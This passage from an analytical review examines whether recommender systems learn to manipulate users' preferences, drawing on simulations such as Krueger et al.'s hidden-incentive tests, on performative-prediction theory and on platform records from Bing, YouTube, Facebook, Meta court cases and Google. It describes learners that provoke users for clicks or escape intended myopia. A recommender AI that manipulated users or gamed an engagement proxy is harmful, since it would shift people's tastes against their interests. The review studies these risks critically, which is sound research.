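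Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep neural networks used in industry might not find it. Their result therefore shows more about which policy earns the most reward in their small simulation than about which policy a commercial system would learn.

### How strong the influence has to be

Whether tampering increases total clicks depends on the average size of the polarisation factor, which the paper doesn't give. To illustrate, we can assume that each right-wing item multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by exactly 1.1, up to the cap of 0.75, and that the recommender already knows the user's politics.

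If the recommender shows 30 left-wing items, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it shows seven right-wing items first, those yield only 0.7 expected clicks, but the chance of a click on a left-wing item rises to 0.4 × 1.1⁷, or about 0.78, which the cap reduces to 0.75. The remaining 23 items then yield 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95, so provoking the user raises expected clicks by about half.

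Over five items, however, provocation produces fewer clicks. Five left-wing items get 2 clicks, while one right-wing item followed by four left-wing ones gets 0.1 + 4 × 0.44 = 1.86. The right-wing item gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing item would and adds 0.04 to each later left-wing item, so provocation increases total clicks only if its effect lasts for at least eight left-wing items.

More generally, let *a* be the chance of a click on an aligned item, *b* the chance for an opposing item, *n* the number of items and *m* the multiplier. Starting with one opposing item pays if

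*m* > 1 + (*a* − *b*) / (*a*(*n* − 1))

With 30 items and the click rates above, *m* must exceed about 1.026. With 300 items, 1.0025 would be enough if the effect never faded, so a long horizon can make up for a weak influence, but only if the influence lasts. A weaker influence can also make the best plan more provocative. At a multiplier of 1.05, the recommender does best by showing 12 opposing items before it switches, for a total of about 14.1 clicks.

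In this version, Russell's claim depends on how much seeing an opposing post increases people's later clicks on their own side's posts, which researchers have to measure in people. For a recommender that looks 30 items ahead, provoking people doesn't increase total clicks if the effect is 1% and lasts half an hour, but increases them substantially if the effect is 10% and lasts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude baseline, which picked sources at random for the first ten items and then kept using the one that had done best. The baseline earned similar rewards, which they took as a sign that a safe policy could have done nearly as well. But ten random picks include about three opposing items on average. With a multiplier of 1.1, those alone would raise the click rate of the strong-left user in the example on left-wing items from 0.40 to about 0.55. The baseline probably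 polarised its users by accident and then benefited from it. A copy of the recommender trained on users with fixed tastes would be a better comparison.

### Learners that were meant to be myopic

If a long horizon creates the incentive, making the learner myopic looks like an easy solution. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this solution in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using the very simple environments mentioned earlier, which they call unit tests.

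In the supervised learning test, a model repeatedly guesses two random numbers that are zero on average, so its best guess is always zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other number will be exactly zero next time, and so easy to predict. A model that does this accepts a worse score now for a better one later, and fails the test.

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The learner is set to count only the current reward, so it should defect.

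Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. For the outer loop, the researchers used population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With this outer loop, the learners often failed, especially in large populations. Each was still trained on immediate results, but those that happened to invest in later results did better at the next comparison and were copied.

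Two further results show how hard it is to keep a learner myopic. Population-based training produced non-myopic learners even when it compared them after every step, which left no time for an investment to pay off between comparisons. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a good score when the comparison comes. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also failed in three of five runs, even without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeats its last move, its data are mostly defection after defection, worth −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, which can make its estimated value for cooperation as high as for defection.

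A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner invests in the future, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached about 20% in some runs with ten learners.

Context swapping made little difference in the researchers' simulated news feed, and they concluded that other remedies were needed. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever topic the top article covers, and types of user who like the top article visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training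 caused less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60% and more above that level. A less accurate recommender might therefore pass an audit that a more accurate one, trained the same way, would fail.

Because the researchers built some change into that feed, the informative result is the comparison between two training methods on the same simulated users. Population-based training resembles, on a small scale, a company that tests several rankers on separate groups of users and keeps the best performer. The company could imitate context swapping by moving users between rankers every day, but this would also hide the slow effects that long tests are meant to find.

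### Estimating a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues tried to give companies a way to check a new recommender for preference shifts before releasing it. Their method represents a user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and multiplies the two to estimate how much the user would value the item. The researchers train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts each user's tastes at the next step. They can then simulate a new recommender, use the network to predict what users would choose from it, feed those choices back in, and repeat.

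The network has data only on people's choices, so the method needs an assumption about how those choices relate to their tastes. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually pick the items they value most, with some randomness. When the researchers deliberately made this assumption somewhat wrong, the network still predicted tastes fairly well.

To judge a shift in tastes, they named "safe shifts" that they were fairly willing to trust, rather than trying to define good and bad changes. They treated large departures from these safe shifts as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the way tastes would develop if the user saw random items, which they call natural preference shifts and use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. A recommender does well if the items people choose under it would also have appealed to their original tastes and to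 the tastes they would have developed on a random feed.

They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, all starting at about 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can satisfy them more reliably. Users also tend to adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. The table gives the average total scores of four recommenders, calculated from the users' true tastes. The penalised recommenders were trained on all three measures, weighted equally.

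| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender produced by far the most engagement by gathering users in one small region of the circle, where they chose items they would initially have valued slightly below zero. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe shifts.

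The penalised system's high total is unsurprising, because it was trained on the same sum used to score it in the table. It also got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that values a 2% gain in time spent would probably consider it large.

The harder test used the learned network for everything, as a real company would have to. The penalised long-horizon recommender trained this way scored 15.52 on users' true tastes, compared with the network's estimate of 15.15. The unpenalised one scored 3.36, compared with an estimate of 7.17. The network ranked the two correctly but overestimated the score of the unpenalised, manipulative recommender by more than a factor of two. A recommender that shifts users' tastes in new ways takes them beyond the records used to train the network, so the network's estimates may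 be least reliable for the systems that most need checking.

Carroll and colleagues designed the method for real records, and the network used only information a platform would have. But they tested it on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's tastes against the truth. They also say they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so.

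### Retraining until the data settle

The third alignment claim, that optimisers distort the data they learn from, has its own mathematics. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, 𝒟(*θ*), which gives the data that would result from using the model with parameters *θ* (not the hidden interests that the same letter stood for earlier). The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

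PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from 𝒟(*θ*)

where ℓ measures the error on one case, *Z*. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself, so that retraining on those data would give the same model again.

The two can differ, as an adaptation of their biased-coin example shows. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default (unrealistic rates, but easy to work with). It charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes default more likely. The riskier group's default rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the lender's prediction for that group is above 50%, and the safer group's rate falls by 2 points for every 10 points its prediction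 is below 50%.

The lender's first model, trained on the old data, predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default. Once the lender sets interest rates accordingly, 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the model becomes stable at 75%, where its prediction matches the outcome. A lender checking its latest records would find the score accurate, although its own pricing caused 5 of those 75 percentage points.

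The optimal model predicts that 83.3% of the riskier group will default, and 76.7% then do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes each borrower's outcome less random. This is Russell's mechanism in a credit score, where a model that accounts for its own influence lowers its error by making people more predictable. Plain retraining doesn't reach this solution because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

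That is less reassuring for feeds, because the lender's model is trained only for accuracy, while a feed also selects the item with the highest predicted value. That selection can make retraining on a slow metric work like reinforcement learning.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining settles down. Their condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature, *γ*, measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change. If

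*ε* < *γ*/*β*

then repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks in each round at least by the factor *εβ*/*γ*. In the lending example, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2. People's reactions must therefore be weak enough for the retrained model to catch up.

If predictions affect people's behavior too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, if a forecaster predicts a traffic jam and everybody avoids the road, it stays empty. The next forecast is for an empty road, so everybody takes it, and the forecasts alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence can fail if any one of their assumptions doesn't hold.

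A further result limits how much can be gained by taking a model's influence into account when choosing it. Under similar assumptions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data. When people react only weakly, a model chosen to exploit its influence is therefore nearly the same as one chosen without regard to it. This agrees with the click example, where provocation stopped being worthwhile below a certain multiplier, although a longer horizon could lower that threshold.

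These theorems fit real systems imperfectly. The error of a neural network is not normally curved in the required way, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The original distribution map also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data. But somebody who has come to like chess videos after a year of recommendations will respond differently when the same model is used again. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a more general map in which the next data depend on both the model and the current data.

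### Drift without planning

A myopic recommender can push people to extremes without planning to. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users who each have a level of interest in each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at every step. For most of the items that end up dominating the feed, a click raises the user's interest a little and a missed click lowers it. Greater interest makes the next click more likely, which in turn raises interest further.

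One simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. A fully myopic recommender always showed the items that currently interested the user most. Two bandit algorithms mixed favourites with some exploration, and a fourth recommender picked items at random. The fifth, a long-run maximiser, knew which items changed interest fastest and always showed those, which maximises clicks in the long run. Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The long-run maximiser changed users' interests fastest by far, followed by the myopic recommender and then the bandits. Even random recommendations changed interests without limit, though much more slowly.

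Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item will eventually pass any limit. The user must see the item repeatedly, and there must always be some chance that a high interest will rise further and a low one fall further. The recommender affects only how fast this happens. The best remedies they found were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no single item appears too often.

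In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern reach a similar result with different assumptions. In their model, users' tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. Suppose a user's liking for an item is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each viewing moves the user's tastes towards the item by a step of 0.1 times that liking. After ten viewings the liking is about 0.83, and after twenty about 0.97. A recommender can therefore pick almost anything a user mildly likes and show it repeatedly until the user likes it strongly. This makes high ratings weak evidence that the recommender understood the user. Dean and Morgenstern also show that a recommender could keep tastes roughly where they started by showing a suitable mixture of items, provided the stock is varied enough.

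These models therefore predict that many users will have narrow or extreme interests whether or not the recommender plans ahead. Evidence for learner-level manipulation would have to show that a recommender that optimizes for later rewards moves people further, or in a different direction, than a myopic one facing the same users. Researchers have made that comparison cleanly only in simulations, because they can't start again with identical users outside them.

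### What the modeller writes in

Simulated users in these experiments change according to rules the researchers wrote, and the rules differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that opposing posts harden users' political views, citing research that this can happen on social media. In Krueger and colleagues' news feed, users become more interested in whatever is at the top. Jiang and colleagues make interest depend on clicks. Real people also get bored, and *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* notes that boredom has the opposite effect. Repetition then makes people like an item less, so a recommender that kept showing the same item would soon do worse.

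The same problem affects models of proxy gaming. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a society of people who either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. The recommender suggests new contacts, and Carvalho measures engagement by how often people replace an old one. People only want to replace cheats, so a recommender that suggests only cheats gets the most engagement until everyone is cheating. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally left this society worse off than ones trained to promote cooperation. The simulation illustrates a bad proxy well, but the conflict between engagement and welfare follows from how Carvalho defined engagement.

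Simulations are better at testing claims about learners than claims about people. They have shown that a standard algorithm can discover a strategy of provoking users and then profiting, without anyone programming it in, and that a learner designed to ignore the future may still take it into account. These findings hold for any population that responds in the assumed way, but rerunning the simulations can't establish whether real users do.

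Adding real data to a simulation helps only if the data include people's reactions. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with real borrowers' records, but they used a formula to determine how borrowers changed their records in response to the score. Carroll and colleagues' approach is better because it would train a network to learn the reactions from records. A platform could at least check whether the network predicts people's choices under a recommender that wasn't in its training data. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, the network's errors in predicting choices were a good guide to how wrong its assumption about tastes was.

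In the click example with 30 items, provocation starts to increase total clicks when one opposing post raises a person's chance of clicking on an aligned post from 40% to about 41%. An experiment that randomly showed some people an opposing post, then recorded one click decision from each person, would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A large platform could do this in an afternoon. It would then have to keep tracking the same people, because an effect that disappears after a few posts would not make up for the clicks lost by showing the opposing post.

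## What platforms' own experiments and records show

An experiment with 35,000 people in each group is routine for a large platform. Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009, and about 10% led to business changes, according to figures quoted by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. At Microsoft, where they worked, only a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. A company that tests thousands of changes and keeps the ones that improve its metrics is optimising, whatever its models have learned. Its records are therefore most useful for assessing organisation-level claims.

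### The Bing bug

The clearest case of a proxy failing on real users was accidental. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made share of all searches and revenue per search top long-term goals, so the bug counted as a success by those measures. Users searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to bad results.

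Kohavi and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Bing's total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users, so only the other two can change. Queries per session should fall as search improves, as long as people are finding answers and not giving up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Suppose people average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If people then get frustrated and use Bing only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short test would end before that happened. Bing made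 sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

In the terms of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, the Bing bug showed that an incentive was present, because worse search results improved the metrics, but no system had learned to exploit it. An automatic process that kept every change with better metrics would have kept the bug. Bing's staff did not keep it, which is some reason to doubt that companies maximise their metrics blindly. But these results were bad enough for anyone to notice, and staff might have missed a change that made search 1% worse.

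In another experiment, Microsoft added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, and recorded clicks went up. This happened because the delay gave browsers more time to report each click, not because people clicked more. A system rewarded for recorded clicks could therefore increase its reward by slowing pages down.

### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

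YouTube was unusually open about why it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012. In a post that year, it cited happier viewers and more revenue, the same two explanations that Gamba and colleagues found in later accounts.

According to the post, YouTube wanted suggestions that increased viewing time on the next video and the ones after it, so a video could earn credit for starting a long session. The objective was therefore no longer strictly myopic, though nothing in the post suggests that it extended to what a viewer would want next month.

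When YouTube extended the change to search later in 2012, it summed up its experiments as "less clicking, more watching". That result is to be expected from a ranker set to favour watching, whether or not viewers were happier.

Uploaders adapted to the new metric within months. Some made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish more of each one, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire. This was proxy gaming by the people being measured, and replacing the proxy changed how they did it but did not stop it.

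In 2016 YouTube changed its recommender again to "focus on satisfaction", a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). The company measured satisfaction with viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also using a metric called "quality watch time", which people familiar with the plans said would affect search results and advertising too. These revisions suggest that YouTube came to consider watch time alone inadequate, although pressure from advertisers and the public may have contributed. They also show that a company can notice and replace a weak proxy, in this case after about four years.

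### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favor "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. People had been posting and commenting less. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published the points the new system gave each interaction, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment, even an insulting one, for 30. Facebook also adjusted these points with multipliers based on how closely people were connected.

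Facebook's own researchers found that the new ranking had unhealthy effects on politics and news. Misinformation, toxicity and violence were especially common in reshared posts. A Polish political party's staff told the company that the new ranking had led them to increase their share of negative posts from about half to 80%. If so, the party was gaming the ranking's proxy, but this is the party's own account, and it may have had other reasons to post more negative content.

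Facebook employees proposed removing the boost that the company's ranking system gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for some political and health content. But according to an internal message from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce the meaningful-interactions metric. This is among the best evidence for organisation-level proxy gaming, because the company had been told about a harm and still gave the metric priority. However, the message is a colleague's summary of a meeting, and the documents don't show how much the metric would have fallen.

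Facebook originally weighted the angry emoji five times as heavily as a like, then cut its weight to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content after the cut, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The old weight had apparently harmed users without increasing their activity, so this case, unlike the previous one, looks more like a setting nobody had checked carefully than a trade of users' welfare for profit. In both cases people chose the weights, so the findings are weak evidence about what the ranking model had learned.

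### What the courts disclosed

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have since revealed documents that the companies did not want to publish. At a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, a lawyer for the plaintiffs showed jurors an email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) dates the email to 2015 and the goal to 2016, while Good Morning America describes a 2016 email with a three-year goal. Zuckerberg answered that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, no longer had such goals.

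The lawyer also showed later "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, Daily Journal reported. A milestone may be a forecast with no bearing on anyone's bonus, so the figures alone don't establish what engineers were told to optimise.

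Instagram's top data scientist testified in Tennessee that the company aimed to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their time in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that their time had been rising too. Bing had adopted almost the same metric to avoid rewarding bad results. But unlike people who return to a search engine with another question, people who return to a feed may do so because they can't stop. One Meta employee worried in writing that trying to increase sessions gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive.

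The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes that remark and other internal material, including a 2023 Instagram presentation. In the presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said it was difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is only a correlation, but if compulsive use drives people away, a company that wants them to stay for years has a commercial reason to reduce it. Planning over a longer horizon would then benefit users, which is the opposite of what Russell's argument implies.

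A less encouraging document in the order suggested that tools such as Take a Break had served as "proof points" but weren't effective at changing behaviour. Zuckerberg said yes when asked under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. But the court decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial. Meta disputes that social media addiction is an established condition and denies that it designs its products to be addictive.

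At the trial that followed in Oakland, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being (Ortutay, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026). Meta has since settled with the states (ABC News, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*, 2026). In the Los Angeles case, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, and both companies said they would appeal. That verdict concerns how carefully the companies designed their products and whether they warned users, so a design could be negligent even if its ranker had learned nothing about manipulation.

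The most direct evidence on welfare comes from Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs say Meta shut the research down because of these findings. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company stopped it because of methodological flaws, TechSpot reported. Participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook, which may affect their answers. They also give up its messages, groups, advertisements and notifications, so the study can't show that the ranking caused the result. The result does suggest that high use is a poor sign of well-being.

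Companies and plaintiffs' lawyers both disclose this kind of evidence selectively. Companies decide which experiments to publish, and engineers seldom write papers about launches that made things worse. Meta also opposed unsealing internal documents in the case, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025). Plaintiffs' lawyers search a huge number of messages for the most damaging lines. An employee who writes "IG is a drug" is giving an opinion, which may or may not rest on data.

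Information can also fail to reach a company's executives. During the Oakland trial, the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to limit his "litigation exposure risk". He said he had not known this, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. Executives who don't see evidence that a metric is failing are less likely to replace it, which makes organisation-level proxy gaming more likely even when nobody intends it.

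### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Google has published a much cleaner experiment on whether a system changes its users. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, and people who see good ones may start to pay more attention, which they call ads sightedness. These changes are hard to measure because a group that sees more ads also has more ads to click on. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the researchers separated changes in users' behavior from the effect of showing them more ads.

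The experimenters first give two random groups the same search page to check that the groups behave alike. For about three months, one group then gets a different page, such as one with more ads, while the other gets the usual page. Everyone stays in the same group throughout. Finally, both groups get the same page again, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned during those three months.

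Suppose the group shown more ads clicks on 12 ads per 100 searches and the control group on 10. Once both groups are shown the same page, the first group clicks on 9.5 and the control group still on 10. The ordinary comparison showed 20% more clicks, but the heavier ad load had made people 5% less likely to click on the same ads.

With this method alone, researchers learn nothing until the treatment has ended, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Every day they draw a fresh random group from a large pool of users who almost always get the usual page, and show it the heavier ad load for that day only. They compare this group with the one that has had the heavier load all along. Both see the same kind of page that day, so the difference again reflects past exposure. In ten such tests, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

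*L*(*t*) = *L*∞(1 − e^(−*kt*))

Here *L*(*t*) is the learned change after *t* days, *L*∞ is the change people would eventually reach, and *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten tests. If half the change took 60 days, a 90-day study would capture about 65% of it.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads Google users had previously seen or clicked on changed how likely they were to click on ads later. Google altered its ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. A short test would probably have favoured more ads. LinkedIn has also run long experiments on the number of ads in its feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan,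 Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports that engagement and revenue often conflict there.

Google's experiment shows that a commercial system caused changes in behaviour that outlasted the treatment. It is less clear whether users' preferences changed. Someone who learns that the ads are useless may want exactly what they wanted before, like zdgroff's viewer who had only lacked information about a channel. Google also followed browsers through cookies, which people can delete, so it lost track of some users. The researchers checked for the resulting bias in several ways, and pointed out that it would be odd for such a bias to vary with ad quality.

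In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to favour ads partly for their effect on how people would respond to later ads. If readiness to click counts as a preference, the company itself was manipulating preferences, since it shifted them because doing so was profitable. Few people would object, because it did this by showing better ads. But the engineers measured the effect and wrote it into the auction themselves, so the change isn't evidence that a learning algorithm discovered the strategy.

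### A sleep campaign that kept people up

A more recent experiment concerns feedback loops. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a constant to the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

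Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the boosted group got a sleep reminder, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks afterwards, then the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

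They explain this with a feedback loop. The recommender had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those people would like them. The campaign forced it to show them one, people responded, and the next update used the new data to choose better videos. On this account, the recommender's own past choices had left gaps in its data, some of which the campaign happened to fill. The explanation supports the organisation-level version of the claim about distorted data and doesn't require the learner to plan.

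The increase in use is well supported. The standard errors were calculated as if each day of a user's activity were independent, which overstates the precision. But even if each user's eight days were identical, the errors would grow by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8, and the late-night effect would still be more than 12 standard errors from zero. As expected, there was no effect on people who didn't open the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the boost didn't apply to.

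The evidence for retraining is weaker, because Luo and colleagues inferred it from changes in the feed rather than observing the model being updated. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, while celebrity entertainment, the promoted category, rose only from 2.03% to 2.04%. Luo and colleagues note that categories popular with celebrity fans generally gained the most, which is consistent with the model having updated its estimate of users' tastes. But the platform's ranking also depends on the time of day. If the campaign got people into the habit of staying up, and the feed contains more games at 2 a.m. than at noon, the mix would change even if the model had learned nothing new about their tastes. Comparing both groups' feeds at the same hour would help distinguish these explanations.

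The effect is also surprisingly large. Among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, late-night use is estimated to have nearly doubled after a single boosted video in a feed of about 400 a day. If retraining is the explanation, small changes to a recommender's data can have large effects. The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show whether users were better off overall with the better-matched feed.

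### Reinforcement learning in use

Recommenders that don't plan could produce all of this evidence. But companies have also used reinforcement learning, and at least one test comes close to isolating the effect of planning.

Facebook's notification system is an early example, and it came up in the replies to zdgroff. Jason Gauci and colleagues at Facebook described it in a 2018 paper on Horizon, the company's reinforcement learning software. The system chooses whether to send or drop each possible notification. It is rewarded for the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification sent. Because it estimates the long-term value of both choices, it can hold back a notification if the person would have visited anyway. Facebook reported more activity after this system replaced one based on supervised learning. But the two systems differed in more than their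 planning horizon, so the gain can't be attributed to planning alone.

YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, which chooses from millions of videos, is named after an algorithm that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described how they trained it on logs from other recommenders, correcting for the fact that those recommenders had chosen what people saw. They added up rewards over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to favour a video that starts an evening of viewing but probably too short to reward a change in taste that takes weeks. Their best-known result, a 0.85% increase in viewing time, came from a correction for showing many videos at once, not from a comparison of long and short horizons.

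Another Google team, led by Eugene Ie, came closer to that comparison in 2019. Their method, SlateQ, estimates how much engagement each video will lead to over the rest of a user's interaction with the site, and how the videos on a screen compete for attention. In a live experiment on YouTube, ranking by this long-term estimate produced more engagement than the existing ranking, which considered only immediate engagement. This is evidence that looking ahead is worthwhile on a real platform, which zdgroff had doubted. Total engagement could have risen because the system changed what people wanted or because it suggested the first episode of a good series, so the result doesn't show which happened.

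Some companies have since tried optimizing over longer periods. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported in 2023 that it used reinforcement learning to shorten the time before users came back to the app. A system with that objective is rewarded for effects that last between visits, so manipulating users' preferences over several days could increase its reward. Stray and colleagues nevertheless wrote the same year that recommender designs had difficulty with long-term outcomes, which is a particular problem for subscription services that need to keep their customers.

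Newer systems show that using reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean optimizing for the long term. Kuaishou's OneRec, introduced in 2025, generates recommendations much as a language model generates text, and the company then improves it with reinforcement learning. OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests at the time of its technical report, and it raised time spent in Kuaishou's two main apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. But the reward for a video comes mainly from another model's prediction of how the user will react to it. This training is closer to a bandit method, which optimizes immediate reward, than to planning over weeks. X's 2026 formula doesn't optimize for outcomes weeks ahead either.

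The experiments on YouTube and Facebook therefore support one claim about the learner, that models trained to count later rewards can find policies that earn more of them. They don't show that the learner manipulates preferences, because none of the reports includes evidence on whether the same users wanted different things afterwards. Google's ad researchers had already published a way to test this, which is to give two groups different rankers for several months, then give both groups the same feed and see whether they still choose differently.

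## What outside experiments and audits of feeds show

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, who had no connection to X, ran a test close to Google's on the platform's users. They put people on different feeds for about seven weeks, then compared their opinions and the accounts they had chosen to follow (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Their experiment is probably the best evidence so far that a commercial ranking algorithm changes political opinions. Neither it nor any other outside study described here shows that an algorithm learned to do this, because outsiders can see how a feed affects people but not whether those effects improve the ranker's score on its objective.

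### Switching X's algorithm on and off

At the time, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from accounts they didn't follow and used an algorithm to order the posts. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

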